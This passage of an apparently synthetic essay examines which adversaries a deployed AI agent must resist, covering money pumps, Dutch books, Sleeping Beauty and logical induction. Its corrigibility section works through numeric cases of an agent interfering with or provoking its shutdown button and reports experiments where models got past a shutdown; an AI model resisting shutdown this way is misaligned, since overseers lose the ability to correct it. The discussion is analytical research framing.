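# Which adversaries must a deployed AI agent be able to resist?

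## What it means for an agent to be exploited, and why it matters by whom

An AI agent is a software system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by trading, negotiating or answering messages. Anyone who deals with it can try to profit at its expense. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has an old test for one such weakness. An agent is exploitable if someone could make it a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with a sure loss. AI safety researchers care about this test because of a well-known argument that any agent able to pass it will behave like an expected-utility maximiser, a mathematical ideal, and such agents tend to have reasons to resist shutdown. But the test is much easier to pass if "someone" means any human trader than if it means any possible adversary.

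### The traveller who goes in circles

The standard example is a traveller with circular preferences. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a wiki that covers AI alignment, the traveller is in Berkeley, prefers San Francisco, and pays $50 for a taxi there. In San Francisco it prefers San Jose and pays another $50. In San Jose it prefers Berkeley and pays a third $50. It is now back where it began, $150 poorer, and may repeat the trip.

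Saying that the traveller prefers San Jose to San Francisco means only that it is disposed to choose San Jose when it can have either. Each ride made sense by that standard, so the problem is the pattern of rides. A money pump is a sequence of trades, like these taxi rides, that exploits an agent through the structure of its preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk*, an early statement of the argument about AI, Omohundro (2009) counts a system as exploited if it loses resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". By this definition, a tourist who enjoys the ride isn't exploited, because the tourist values the enjoyment.

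If the traveller knows all three offers in advance, it can avoid being exploited by working backwards. Once in San Jose it would pay to go on to Berkeley, so taking the second ride would mean ending up in Berkeley, which it likes less than San Francisco. It therefore takes the first ride and refuses the second, having paid $50 to reach a place it prefers. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a philosopher's defence of this style of reasoning, accepts this reply but rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer protects the traveller.

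In the taxi version of the new arrangement, the traveller is in Berkeley and knows that it will get up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the sequence. The first offer is to pay $50 and stay in Berkeley. If it refuses, it is offered a free ride to San Jose, and if it refuses that too, a free ride to San Francisco. It would accept the last offer. Refusing the second offer therefore means going to San Francisco, and since it prefers San Jose, it would accept the second. Refusing the first offer therefore means going to San Jose, and it would rather be in Berkeley with $50 less, which is exactly what it paid for the third taxi. So it pays $50 to stay in Berkeley, even though it knows the whole plan and could have stayed for free by refusing all three offers.

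Gustafsson argues that a money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knew what it was facing, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. Real opponents, however, can withhold what they know.

The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that exploits an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. A bookmaker can sell this person a $1 ticket on heads for 60 cents and a $1 ticket on tails for 70 cents. Both prices look fair to the buyer, who has now spent $1.30 on a pair of tickets that always returns $1. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the general result that whenever an agent's betting odds break the rules of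 probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. Given limits on which bets are allowed, no such set exists when the odds obey the rules.

The phrase "sure loss" is slightly misleading, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the loss is sure only if the parties place and settle the bets. Someone with the strange coin beliefs may decline to gamble, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to notice them.

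Exploitability is also a narrower idea than being taken advantage of, which includes fraud, threats and theft. A seller who lies about a car's mileage takes advantage of the buyer, but the loss comes from false information, and even a buyer with perfectly orderly preferences would suffer it.

### From exploitation to expected utility

The argument about AI depends on four conditions on preferences among options, including gambles. These conditions are known as the axioms of expected utility theory.

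- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or values them exactly equally.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it gets the rest of the time.

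The traveller breaks transitivity. An agent that satisfies all four acts as if it had a utility function *u*, a score for each possible outcome *o*, and always chose the option X with the highest probability-weighted average score:

$$EU(X) = \sum_{o} p_X(o)\, u(o)$$

In Yudkowsky's example, an apple scores 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to swap your apple for a coin flip that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, and the apple is worth 1, so you swap. The claim concerns only the agent's observable choices, so the agent need not store such scores internally.

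With that in place, the argument runs:

1. For any agent that breaks one of the axioms, there is a series of offers that the agent would accept and that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not be open to such losses.
3. An agent that satisfies all the axioms acts as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. So sufficiently capable AI agents will act as expected-utility maximisers.

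Step 3 is a theorem. Step 1 rests mostly on money-pump arguments. Gustafsson claims to have compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity only something that is "almost a money-pump argument". For step 2, Arbital suggests that programmers will notice their system wasting money on circular taxi rides and fix it, that training will penalise the waste, or that the system will modify itself. None of this requires anyone to care about rationality as such. Philosophers have attacked steps 1 and 2, but the argument has shaped a good deal of thinking about what advanced AI will be like.

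### Why the conclusion threatens shutdown

If the argument works, it is a problem for anyone who wants to correct an AI agent after building it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as corrective intervention. An expected-utility maximiser has a default incentive to resist such intervention, because its current utility function usually gives a low score to any future in which the agent stops or pursues something else.

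As a made-up example, suppose an agent expects 100 units of utility if it keeps working and 0 if its programmers press the shutdown button, and it puts the chance of a press at one half. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 50. Now suppose the agent can cut the chance of a press to one in ten, but the effort lowers the utility of continued work to 90. Interfering has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the agent interferes.

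Rewarding the agent for shutting down is the obvious fix, but too large a reward can give it a reason to behave alarmingly so that someone will press the button. Suppose shutdown is worth 200 and leaving the button alone is worth 150. Giving up 10 units to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 200 = 189, so the agent does better by provoking a press. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. In their simple model, setting the two payoffs equal removes the incentive to cause or prevent a press, but they found no proposal that met all their requirements, including that any new agents the system builds must also obey shutdown commands.

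The difficulty also arises for agents that don't satisfy every assumption of expected utility theory. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves related theorems for a wider class of agents. Under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and the more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to do so.

There is some experimental evidence that models resist shutdown, but it only weakly supports this particular story. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got past the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for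 GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad is unimpressed because the task involved no serious harm and because, in a follow-up by another team, clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. A model told to finish a task also has a reason to continue whether or not it maximises anything.

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the designers intend the agent to follow. Deference means letting a principal's instruction, correction or shutdown order override the agent's own judgement. An agent is shutdownable if it is not disposed to resist shutdown by those entitled to order it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) similarly defines a corrigible agent as one that does not resist changes by "authorized parties", so it may still resist everyone else.

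One response is to build agents that deliberately violate an axiom. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) refers in its title to two such violations, one of completeness and one of continuity. By step 1 of the argument, the violations that make such an agent docile also make it exploitable, and how much it loses depends on which adversaries it encounters.

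### Exploitable by whom

The requirement to avoid every Dutch book, taken literally, is impossible to meet. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the agent does not. Suppose an agent gives a 10% chance to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, which is sensible if it has not computed the digit. A bookmaker who has computed it knows which side of the bet to take and cannot lose. An agent safe from all such bookmakers would have to know every logical truth, and no computer does.

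So the requirement needs a second ingredient. An adversary class is the set of opponents, described by their computing power, knowledge, persistence and access, against which an agent has to hold up. An agent passes against class *C*, with tolerance *e*, if no member of *C* can impose a loss above *e* on it. Writing *L*(*a*, *m*) for the largest sure loss that opponent *m* can impose on agent *a* through offers that *a* accepts, the agents that pass are

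$$\text{Pass}(C, e) = \{\, a : L(a, m) \le e \ \text{ for every } m \in C \,\}$$

Enlarging the class can only shrink this set:

$$C \subseteq D \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Pass}(D, e) \subseteq \text{Pass}(C, e)$$

If no member of *D* can make the agent lose more than *e*, and every member of *C* is also a member of *D*, then no member of *C* can either. Expanding the class of opponents from *C* to *D* therefore cannot enlarge the set of agents that keep their losses within *e*, though the set may stay the same size if the added opponents are no better at exploitation than those already in *C*. Raising the tolerance *e* can add agents to the set but cannot remove any.

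The traveller shows how much the verdict can move. Against a driver who only goes from Berkeley to San Francisco, it passes with a tolerance of zero, since it gets a ride it wanted at a price it was happy to pay. Against a taxi firm that serves all three routes and takes each customer round once, it passes only if the tolerance is at least $150. If the firm can keep coming back, no tolerance smaller than the traveller's whole purse will do. (There is a catch. Three unconnected drivers with one route each would drain the traveller just as the firm does, without any of them intending it. Where opponents can act together, or merely one after another, the group has to count as a member of the class.)

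Game theorists usually measure exploitability against the worst possible opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as the amount that a best-responding adversary wins beyond the value of the game. This is looser than a sure loss because it includes losses on average, but the choice of opponent matters in the same way. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against someone who picks at random and loses every round to someone who picks paper. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to test game-playing programs against an exact worst-case adversary, since a brittle program can look strong against a fixed set of opponents.

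A rock-paper-scissors player who picks at random can't be exploited, but also wins nothing on average against an opponent who always picks rock. Similarly, designers who demand safety against every opponent may give up gains against the ones their agent actually meets.

There are four serious candidates for the adversaries a deployed AI agent must be able to resist. The first is polynomial-time traders, which are betting algorithms whose daily computation grows at most polynomially with the day number. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs a reasoner whose probabilities none of these traders can exploit without limit. The second is people. Arbital predicts that humans will be unable to foresee any large incoherence in advanced agents' behaviour. The third is other AI systems of similar ability, which an agent meets as trading partners and rivals when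 both sides of a deal have automated it. The fourth is stronger models built later, which create a capability gap (a difference in ability) in the opponent's favour.

That last class is the hardest to test against, because its members do not exist yet. Omohundro noticed a version of this problem in 2008, arguing that markets and evolution put pressure only on the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI examining its own design would consider every possible vulnerability, as far as its resources allowed. An agent that has survived years of trading has shown only that it can resist the traders it met.

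For most pairs of the four classes, an agent's passing against one doesn't show that it would pass against the other. The monotonicity result ranks two classes only when one contains the other, which is not true of most pairs here. For example, a person who has read the agent's private messages may be able to extract money that a fast algorithm without that access cannot, while the algorithm can do calculations that no person could finish.

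## What an exploiter needs: knowledge, computing power, persistence and access

To exploit an agent, an opponent must know something about it, work out a profitable series of offers, keep making offers for long enough, and be able to deal with the agent in the first place. Opponents who are strong in one of these respects are often weak in another, so the four adversary classes are hard to rank.

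### The equal-information rule

Philosophers who use Dutch books to test beliefs usually forbid the bookmaker to know more than the agent. Without this rule, everyone would fail the test, however sensible their beliefs. A bookmaker who has seen a coin land heads can pay an agent 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 on heads, then collect the dollar.

The Sleeping Beauty problem shows how much can depend on the rule. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result, then put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of waking. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say one half, because she has learned nothing relevant about the coin. Others say one third, because if the experimenters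 ran the procedure many times, two thirds of the wakings would follow tails.

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock defended one third with a Dutch book, which Bradley and Leitgeb describe and criticise in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*. Suppose Beauty sticks to one half. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her an even bet of £15 on tails, and at each waking an even bet of £10 on heads. She accepts them all because they look fair to her.

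| Coin | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | none | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

If she had switched to one third on waking, she would have demanded £20 in winnings for each £10 she risked. Heads would then leave her £5 up and tails £5 down, so she would no longer face a sure loss. The bookmaker can't restore the sure loss by changing the stakes. If Beauty stakes *y* on Sunday and *x* at each waking, her total is 2*x* − *y* after heads and *y* − 2*x* after tails, and these can't both be negative.

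That proof assumes that the bookmaker makes the same offer at every waking. He has to, because under the equal-information rule he takes the same drug as Beauty and doesn't know the day either. If he has a calendar, he can offer her an even £5 bet on tails on Sunday, stay away on Monday, and on Tuesday offer a bet on heads that wins her £20 or loses her £10. After heads, she loses £5 and doesn't see him again. After tails, she wins £5 and then loses £10, so she is £5 poorer either way. But if she knows that he skips Monday, she can infer from his arrival that the coin landed tails, and she refuses the second bet.

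Bradley and Leitgeb accept that Beauty should bet as if the chance of heads were one third, but they deny that she should believe it. They compare her to someone offered an even bet on heads after the coin has landed. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, a trickster has replaced everyone's notes with perfect forgeries, and neither party can tell. The chance of heads is still one half, but the bettor can lose real money and can't win any. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find this criticism unconvincing. They have other worries about Hitchcock's argument, and offer a new Dutch book for one third that they think avoids those worries. But *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* cites a result by Halpern that Beauty is also open to a Dutch book if she believes the chance is one third.

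A trading agent can assign perfectly reasonable probabilities and still lose steadily to someone who controls when bets appear or how much is at stake, so this section does not need to settle the dispute about belief.

Zollman and Dorst (2024) argue in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* that the agent and the bookmaker should have the same evidence, which isn't quite the same as having the same knowledge. If an agent is staring at a coin that shows heads but fails to take this in, there is no reason to stop the bookmaker from looking at the coin too. Zollman and Dorst also extend the rule to computing power. If an agent can't solve a certain class of hard problems, losing money to a bookmaker who can solve them proves little. They reason that a loss counts as "sure" only if the agent could have known about it beforehand.

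This extension matters because the standard theory of rational belief makes no allowance for limited computation. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells describes the theory's assumption of logical omniscience, under which an agent gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and the probability it gives to one or the other of two logically incompatible claims is the sum of its probabilities for each. He calls this very unrealistic for any real scientist, given how much our languages can express. Without this assumption, an agent can lose a bet because of one logical fact it doesn't know, like the agent who hadn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π.

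The equal-information rule is good for deciding whether an agent's beliefs are rational, but a designer who wants to know how much the agent will lose has to consider opponents who break it.

### Knowing the agent

An exploiter also needs to know the agent's preferences and probabilities. Christensen (1996) reports a common complaint about Dutch book arguments, that no clever bookmaker both knows our degrees of belief and can force us to bet. This is less reassuring for a software agent than for people, whose minds are hard to inspect, because an opponent may be able to get a copy of the same model, try thousands of offers on it in private, and then make only the offers that worked.

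Sometimes an opponent needs only to know how the agent makes decisions. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz shows that even a sane agent can have circular preferences, for instance when it compares options in several respects and goes with the majority. Suppose a purchasing agent ranks three suppliers, A, B and C. On price the order is A, B, C. On quality it is B, C, A, and on speed it is C, A, B. The agent then prefers A to B (on price and speed), B to C (on price and quality), and C to A (on quality and speed). Anyone who knows the rule and the three rankings can work out the cycle without observing a trade. The majorities can also be large. Rabinowicz describes a case with a hundred options and a hundred respects of comparison, in which each preference in the cycle has ninety-nine respects in its favour.

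Opponents can learn still more when they deal with several copies of an agent. In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani describe a man called Larry who wants to see fireworks, which are at the square, the marina or the park. He takes whichever bus comes first. If he finds no fireworks at the marina, he becomes confident that they are at the square. If he finds none at the park, he becomes confident that they are at the marina, and if he finds none at the square, he becomes confident that they are at the park. In each case he accepts a bet that wins 9 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

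If there is a Larry in each place and the fireworks are at the square, the Larry at the marina wins 9, the Larry at the park loses 10, and the group is down 1. The same happens wherever the fireworks are. Each Larry's beliefs are consistent on their own, but together the three don't fit any single initial view of where the fireworks were likely to be. Catonini and Lanzani conclude that a population can suffer such losses when its members don't share their experiences. A company that runs thousands of separate copies of one agent has such a population, and it pays all their losses.

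Agents that start with the same beliefs can still be exploited. Catonini and Lanzani discuss an earlier result by Chen and colleagues, in which such agents update correctly but on different information. Suppose one copy of an agent has heard good news about a shipment and will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it arrives, while another copy has heard bad news and will sell the same ticket for 30 cents. A bookmaker who buys from the second copy and sells to the first makes 40 cents without knowing anything about the shipment.

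### Learning from the agent's answers

An opponent who starts out ignorant can learn by making offers and watching what happens. Zollman and Dorst compare bookmakers who can and can't learn this way.

In their example, an agent is 50% confident today that a fair coin lands heads. Tomorrow, the agent will be certain of heads if the coin has landed heads, but will stay at 50% if it has landed tails. Its average future confidence in heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, not its present 50%. This violates the Reflection principle, according to which your present confidence in something should equal the average confidence you expect to have in it later.

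Zollman and Dorst consider two agents that are at 50% tomorrow but don't work out that the coin landed tails, even though heads would have made them certain. The first lacks self-knowledge: it doesn't know that it is at 50%, so it can't reason from that fact. The second is unstable: it knows that it is at 50%, but no longer believes that heads would have made it certain.

Suppose first that the agent must post a price each day for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and must buy or sell at that price. Today the bookmaker buys one ticket from the agent for 50 cents. If the price rises to $1 tomorrow, he keeps the ticket and collects $1. If the price is still 50 cents, he knows the coin landed tails, and he sells the agent two worthless tickets for $1 in total. The agent loses 50 cents either way. The bookmaker doesn't need to look at the coin, because he can infer how it landed from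 the agent's price.

An agent that posts no prices can also reveal its beliefs, through the offers it accepts or refuses. Suppose the bookmaker buys ten tickets on heads from it today for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents, which costs him at most one cent. An agent that is certain of heads accepts, and he collects $1 on each of the other nine, for a total profit of $4.99. An agent that gives heads a 50% chance refuses, and he sells it twenty worthless tickets for $10, for a total profit of $5.

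The unstable agent still loses if the bookmaker has to decide today on everything he will offer on both days. Today's bet costs the agent $1 if the coin lands heads and it notices, pays $2 if the coin lands tails, and costs $100 if the coin lands heads and it fails to notice. Since the agent is certain today that it would notice, the bet looks worth 50 cents on average. Tomorrow's bet is void if the agent is certain of heads, and otherwise pays $7 for heads and costs $3 for tails. If the coin lands tails, the agent will by then think it equally likely that the coin landed heads and it failed to notice, so this bet will look worth $2. The two bets together cost it $1, however the coin lands. But Zollman and Dorst report that no fixed set of offers can guarantee a loss for the agent that lacks self-knowledge, so a bookmaker has to be able to adapt his offers to exploit that agent.

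The agent can defend itself against opponents who adapt by watching its own behaviour. When it turns down the 99-cent ticket, it can reason that it would only have done so after tails, and then refuse the twenty tickets as well. This requires it to remember what it just did, so an AI agent that starts every conversation afresh can't use this defence across conversations against an opponent who keeps notes.

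Being unpredictable doesn't protect an agent much either. Zollman and Dorst point out that if an agent's answers are noisy, no series of offers leads to a strictly sure loss, because the agent may refuse one of them. A test that counted only strictly sure losses would therefore pass a noisy agent even if it lost money on average. This applies to language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. Take an agent that is 75% confident of heads and 75% confident of tails. Without noise, a bookmaker sells it a $1 ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.50 and pays out $1. If the agent accepts each ticket only 80% of the time, the bookmaker sometimes gets stuck with a one-sided bet, but still makes 40 cents per toss on average. Over 1,000 tosses he would make about $400, and very rarely less than $370.

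### Persistence

The traveller with circular preferences could avoid the simplest money pump by looking ahead, as long as the exploiter stopped after one refusal. Rabinowicz pointed out in 1997 that foresight fails against an exploiter who keeps making offers after being refused.

In the taxi example, the traveller starts in Berkeley and still prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, each by more than $50. On each of three days, the taxi firm will offer a $50 ride from the traveller's current city to the one the traveller likes better. The traveller knows all of this and reasons backwards from the last day.

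1. On the third day it will accept, since there are no more offers to come and it prefers the other city.
2. On the second day it will also accept. Suppose it is in San Francisco. Riding now means going on to Berkeley on the third day, and refusing means ending up in San Jose. It prefers Berkeley by more than the extra $50. The same reasoning applies in the other cities.
3. On the first day, riding means ending up back in Berkeley with $150 gone. Refusing means ending up in San Jose with $100 gone. It prefers Berkeley by more than $50, so it rides.

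So the traveller knowingly completes the whole circuit. Refusing the first ride would only delay the trip, because the firm will be back tomorrow. If the firm were limited to two visits, the traveller would accept both rides, by the same reasoning, and finish in San Jose, $100 poorer and in a city it likes less than the one it left. Only a limit of one visit protects the traveller, and that limit fails if the firm can come back under another name.

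To work backwards, the traveller has to expect that it will choose rationally on later days even if it has just chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this implausible and give a pump that needs weaker assumptions. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also avoid this assumption in a new argument about ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. (An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on a draw from an urn that is half red and half black than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins.) They argue that under general conditions such agents will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept for free.

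Rabinowicz doesn't think any of this proves that circular preferences are irrational. He also points out that a resolute agent, which makes a plan and sticks to it, can't be pumped. A traveller that resolves to stay in Berkeley and then refuses all three rides loses nothing. Rabinowicz denies that rationality requires resoluteness, but a programmer doesn't need to settle that question to build an agent that sticks to its plans even when a later offer looks attractive.

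### How hard it is to find an exploit

Exploits can be hard to spot even when all the prices are public. Doty (2026), in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, imagines a market in $1 tickets on whether two share indices, the NASDAQ and the S&P 500, will rise by 1% by Friday. Sellers ask 40 cents for a ticket on the NASDAQ and 50 cents for one on the S&P. Buyers bid 30 cents for a ticket on both rising and 70 cents for a ticket on at least one rising. No single price looks odd, but an exploiter can buy the first two tickets for 90 cents, sell the other two for $1, and keep 10 cents whatever happens. If both indices rise, the exploiter collects $2 and pays $2. If only one rises, the exploiter collects $1 and pays $1, and if neither does, nobody pays anything.

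Checking this meant going through four scenarios, because each of the two indices either rises or doesn't. With *n* events there can be 2ⁿ scenarios. For 60 events that is about 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a billion per second would need over 36 years.

Doty proves that the problem is equivalent to a well-known puzzle called MaxSAT, which asks how many statements on a list can be true at once. The trick is to treat every purchase as a sale. Buying a ticket on a claim for 40 cents has the same net result as selling a ticket on its negation for 60 cents. So the exploiter has in effect sold four tickets, on these statements:

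- the NASDAQ does not rise (60 cents)
- the S&P does not rise (50 cents)
- both rise (30 cents)
- at least one rises (70 cents)

The total is $2.10. At most two of the statements can be true together, so the exploiter never pays out more than $2.

A single ticket shows why such checks are hard in general. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a long logical formula is true. Buying it for one cent is a sure loss exactly when no combination of facts makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula has this property is a standard example of a problem in the class coNP, where a "no" always has a short proof (here, one combination that makes the ticket pay) but a "yes" may require ruling out every combination. Checking a set of bets for coherence is therefore coNP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

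Circular preferences over an ordinary list of options are much easier to find. With 1,000 options there are about 500,000 pairs, and a program that knows the agent's preference in each pair can quickly find a cycle, if there is one, and the cycle that earns the most per trade. An exploiter needs only one profitable cycle, so it can skip the harder calculations that an economist might need for a fair measure of how inconsistent a shopper is. One is the average loss over all cycles, which is hard to compute because there can be exponentially many of them. Another is finding the cycle with the largest total loss when no option may appear twice.

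For similar reasons, an agent shouldn't rely on coNP-hardness for protection. This is a worst-case result, meaning that some sets of bets are very hard to check, but those in a real market may be easy. Programs often solve large practical instances of problems that are hard in theory. An exploiter can also start from a rule of probability that the agent often breaks and look for prices that fit it, as in the share index example, instead of testing every combination of bets.

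Worse, an opponent can use a problem's hardness against the agent. Suppose it multiplies two 300-digit primes and offers bets on the last digit of the smaller one. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is far harder. The agent reasonably gives about a 25% chance to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9, while the opponent already knows the answer. If the two have identical computers, Zollman and Dorst's rule about equal computing power would allow this match, but their condition that the agent could have known about the loss beforehand would exclude it. An agent can protect itself by refusing bets on puzzles the opponent has chosen, which takes no computing power.

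### Access, rivals and the conditions for a real loss

To profit from an exploit, an adversary must be able to make the offers it requires. If an agent has circular preferences over three rare minerals, for example, only someone who can supply those minerals can profit from this. The agent must also be willing to deal with the adversary, or unable to refuse.

Competition between exploiters can also protect the agent. Suppose each taxi ride costs $5 in fuel. A firm with the only taxis in town can charge the traveller $50 a ride and make $135 on each three-ride loop. If a second firm discovers the same customer, both have a reason to undercut each other until the price is close to $5. The traveller still goes in circles, but a loop now costs it about $15, almost all of it for fuel. If the traveller were swapping electronic claims that cost nothing to transfer, the loss would practically disappear.

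This protection depends on the strong assumptions that rivals notice the same weakness and can reach the agent, and that the agent compares their prices. An agent that negotiates in private with one supplier doesn't have this protection. The agent also has to understand what it is buying. For example, agents might buy a worthless token whenever the previous buyer made a profit. The first buys at $10 and sells at $12, the second sells at $14, and so on until no buyers are left and the last owner loses everything it paid. Adding more sellers wouldn't fix this, because the agents' mistake is treating earlier buyers' profits as evidence that the token is worth having.

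An adversary can profit from an agent's exploitable preferences only if it knows or can discover them, wants to take advantage of them, and has the goods and the opportunity to do so. Even then, a money pump may not be the easiest way to get the agent's money. Someone who sells minerals to the agent, for example, may find it quicker to lie about their purity. These conditions often fail to hold. Company boards commonly decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences as it did for the purchasing agent, yet companies survive in highly competitive markets without outsiders exploiting these cycles.

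An agent can also lose without an adversary, as the traveller would to three unconnected drivers. But such accidents happen only in situations that arise naturally, whereas an adversary can search for the one situation in which the agent does badly.

### The four classes compared

The table compares the four adversary classes in these respects. The entries describe typical members, and some individuals will differ.

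| Adversary class | Knowledge | Computing power | Persistence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time traders | The agent's prices, and whatever they can calculate | Grows at most polynomially with the day number | Every day, without end | Bets at the agent's prices |
| People | Local facts and inside information, but rarely the agent's exact preferences | Small without software | Limited by patience, though people can take turns | Conversation, accounts, contracts, sometimes the agent's own computer |
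| AI systems of similar ability | Possibly a copy of the agent to practise on | About the same as the agent's | Thousands of rounds at little cost | Whatever channels the agent's owner opens to trading partners |
| Stronger future models | Possibly a copy of the agent and years of its records | More than the agent's | At least as great as today's systems | None until they exist, then the same channels if the agent is still in use |

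One opponent is certain to be at least as dangerous as another if it has every advantage that the other has. Write *m* ≽ *n* when opponent *m* knows everything that *n* knows, can do every calculation that *n* can do, can carry on for at least as long, and can use every channel that *n* can use. Then *m* can simply copy whatever *n* would have done, so with *L*(*a*, *m*) again standing for the largest sure loss that *m* can impose on agent *a*,

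$$m \succeq n \;\Rightarrow\; L(a, m) \ge L(a, n) \ \text{ for every agent } a$$

Few pairs of classes meet this condition. A model that is far more intelligent than a person but can only submit bids to an auction has fewer ways to cause a loss than a clerk who can edit the agent's memory. The most plausible ranking places stronger future models above today's AI systems, but it holds only if the stronger model has the same access and at least the same information.

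Opponents can also combine their advantages. A person with accounts and inside information can use a capable model to do the calculations and keep trying indefinitely. Suppose a clerk knows the highest price that a purchasing agent will pay but can't work out which combination of contracts would exploit it. A model could find that combination if it had the price. The agent may be safe from each of them separately but lose heavily when the clerk gives the model the price.

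## Polynomial-time traders: resisting every efficient betting strategy

Polynomial-time traders are the only one of the four adversary classes that a reasoner has been proven able to resist. Garrabrant and colleagues define the logical induction criterion and give an algorithm that meets it. A reasoner meets the criterion if no efficient program can keep profiting from its mistakes forever. This is a weaker requirement than avoiding every Dutch book, which is impossible.

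### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

The reasoner in this theory assigns probabilities to sentences in a formal language, including unproved conjectures and claims about what a program will output. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a 75% chance, it must buy or sell shares in that sentence at 75 cents whenever anyone asks. It publishes new prices every day.

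The reasoner learns which sentences are true from a deductive process, which adds to a list of established sentences each day and never removes any. For example, the list on day *n* might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner tries to give high prices to sentences before they appear on the list.

In this theory, a world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day *n* if it agrees with the list so far and obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". If the list contains only "A or B", there are plausible worlds where only A is true, where only B is true, and where both are true. Some plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, but the list hasn't ruled them out yet. The theory therefore drops the assumption of logical omniscience, which Eells found unrealistic.

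A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy and sell. Its orders can depend on the day number and on all the prices so far, including today's. The polynomial limit on its daily computing time can be any fixed power of the day number. For example, a limit of *n*² steps on day *n* allows 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000.

A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. Without this rule, some sentences would have no price that would protect the reasoner from losses. Consider the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." Buyers profit if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore make money at any price. A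 continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that when a logical inductor faces a series of such sentences, its prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they are above or below it.

### A trader whose profit has no ceiling

To decide whether a trader exploits the reasoner, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every plausible world on every day. Let *W*(*H*ₙ) be the value in world *W* of the trader's shares, debts and cash on day *n*. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values have a floor but no ceiling:

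$$\inf_{n,\,W} W(H_n) > -\infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sup_{n,\,W} W(H_n) = \infty$$

where *W* ranges over the worlds that are plausible on day *n*.

Suppose the deductive process will prove a sentence on day 30, but the reasoner prices it at 90 cents every day, both before and after the proof. A trader buys one share a day.

| Day | Total spent | Lowest plausible value of the shares | Lowest plausible net worth |
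|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.00 | $0 | −$9.00 |
| 29 | $26.10 | $0 | −$26.10 |
| 30 | $27.00 | $30 | +$3.00 |
| 1,000 | $900.00 | $1,000 | +$100.00 |

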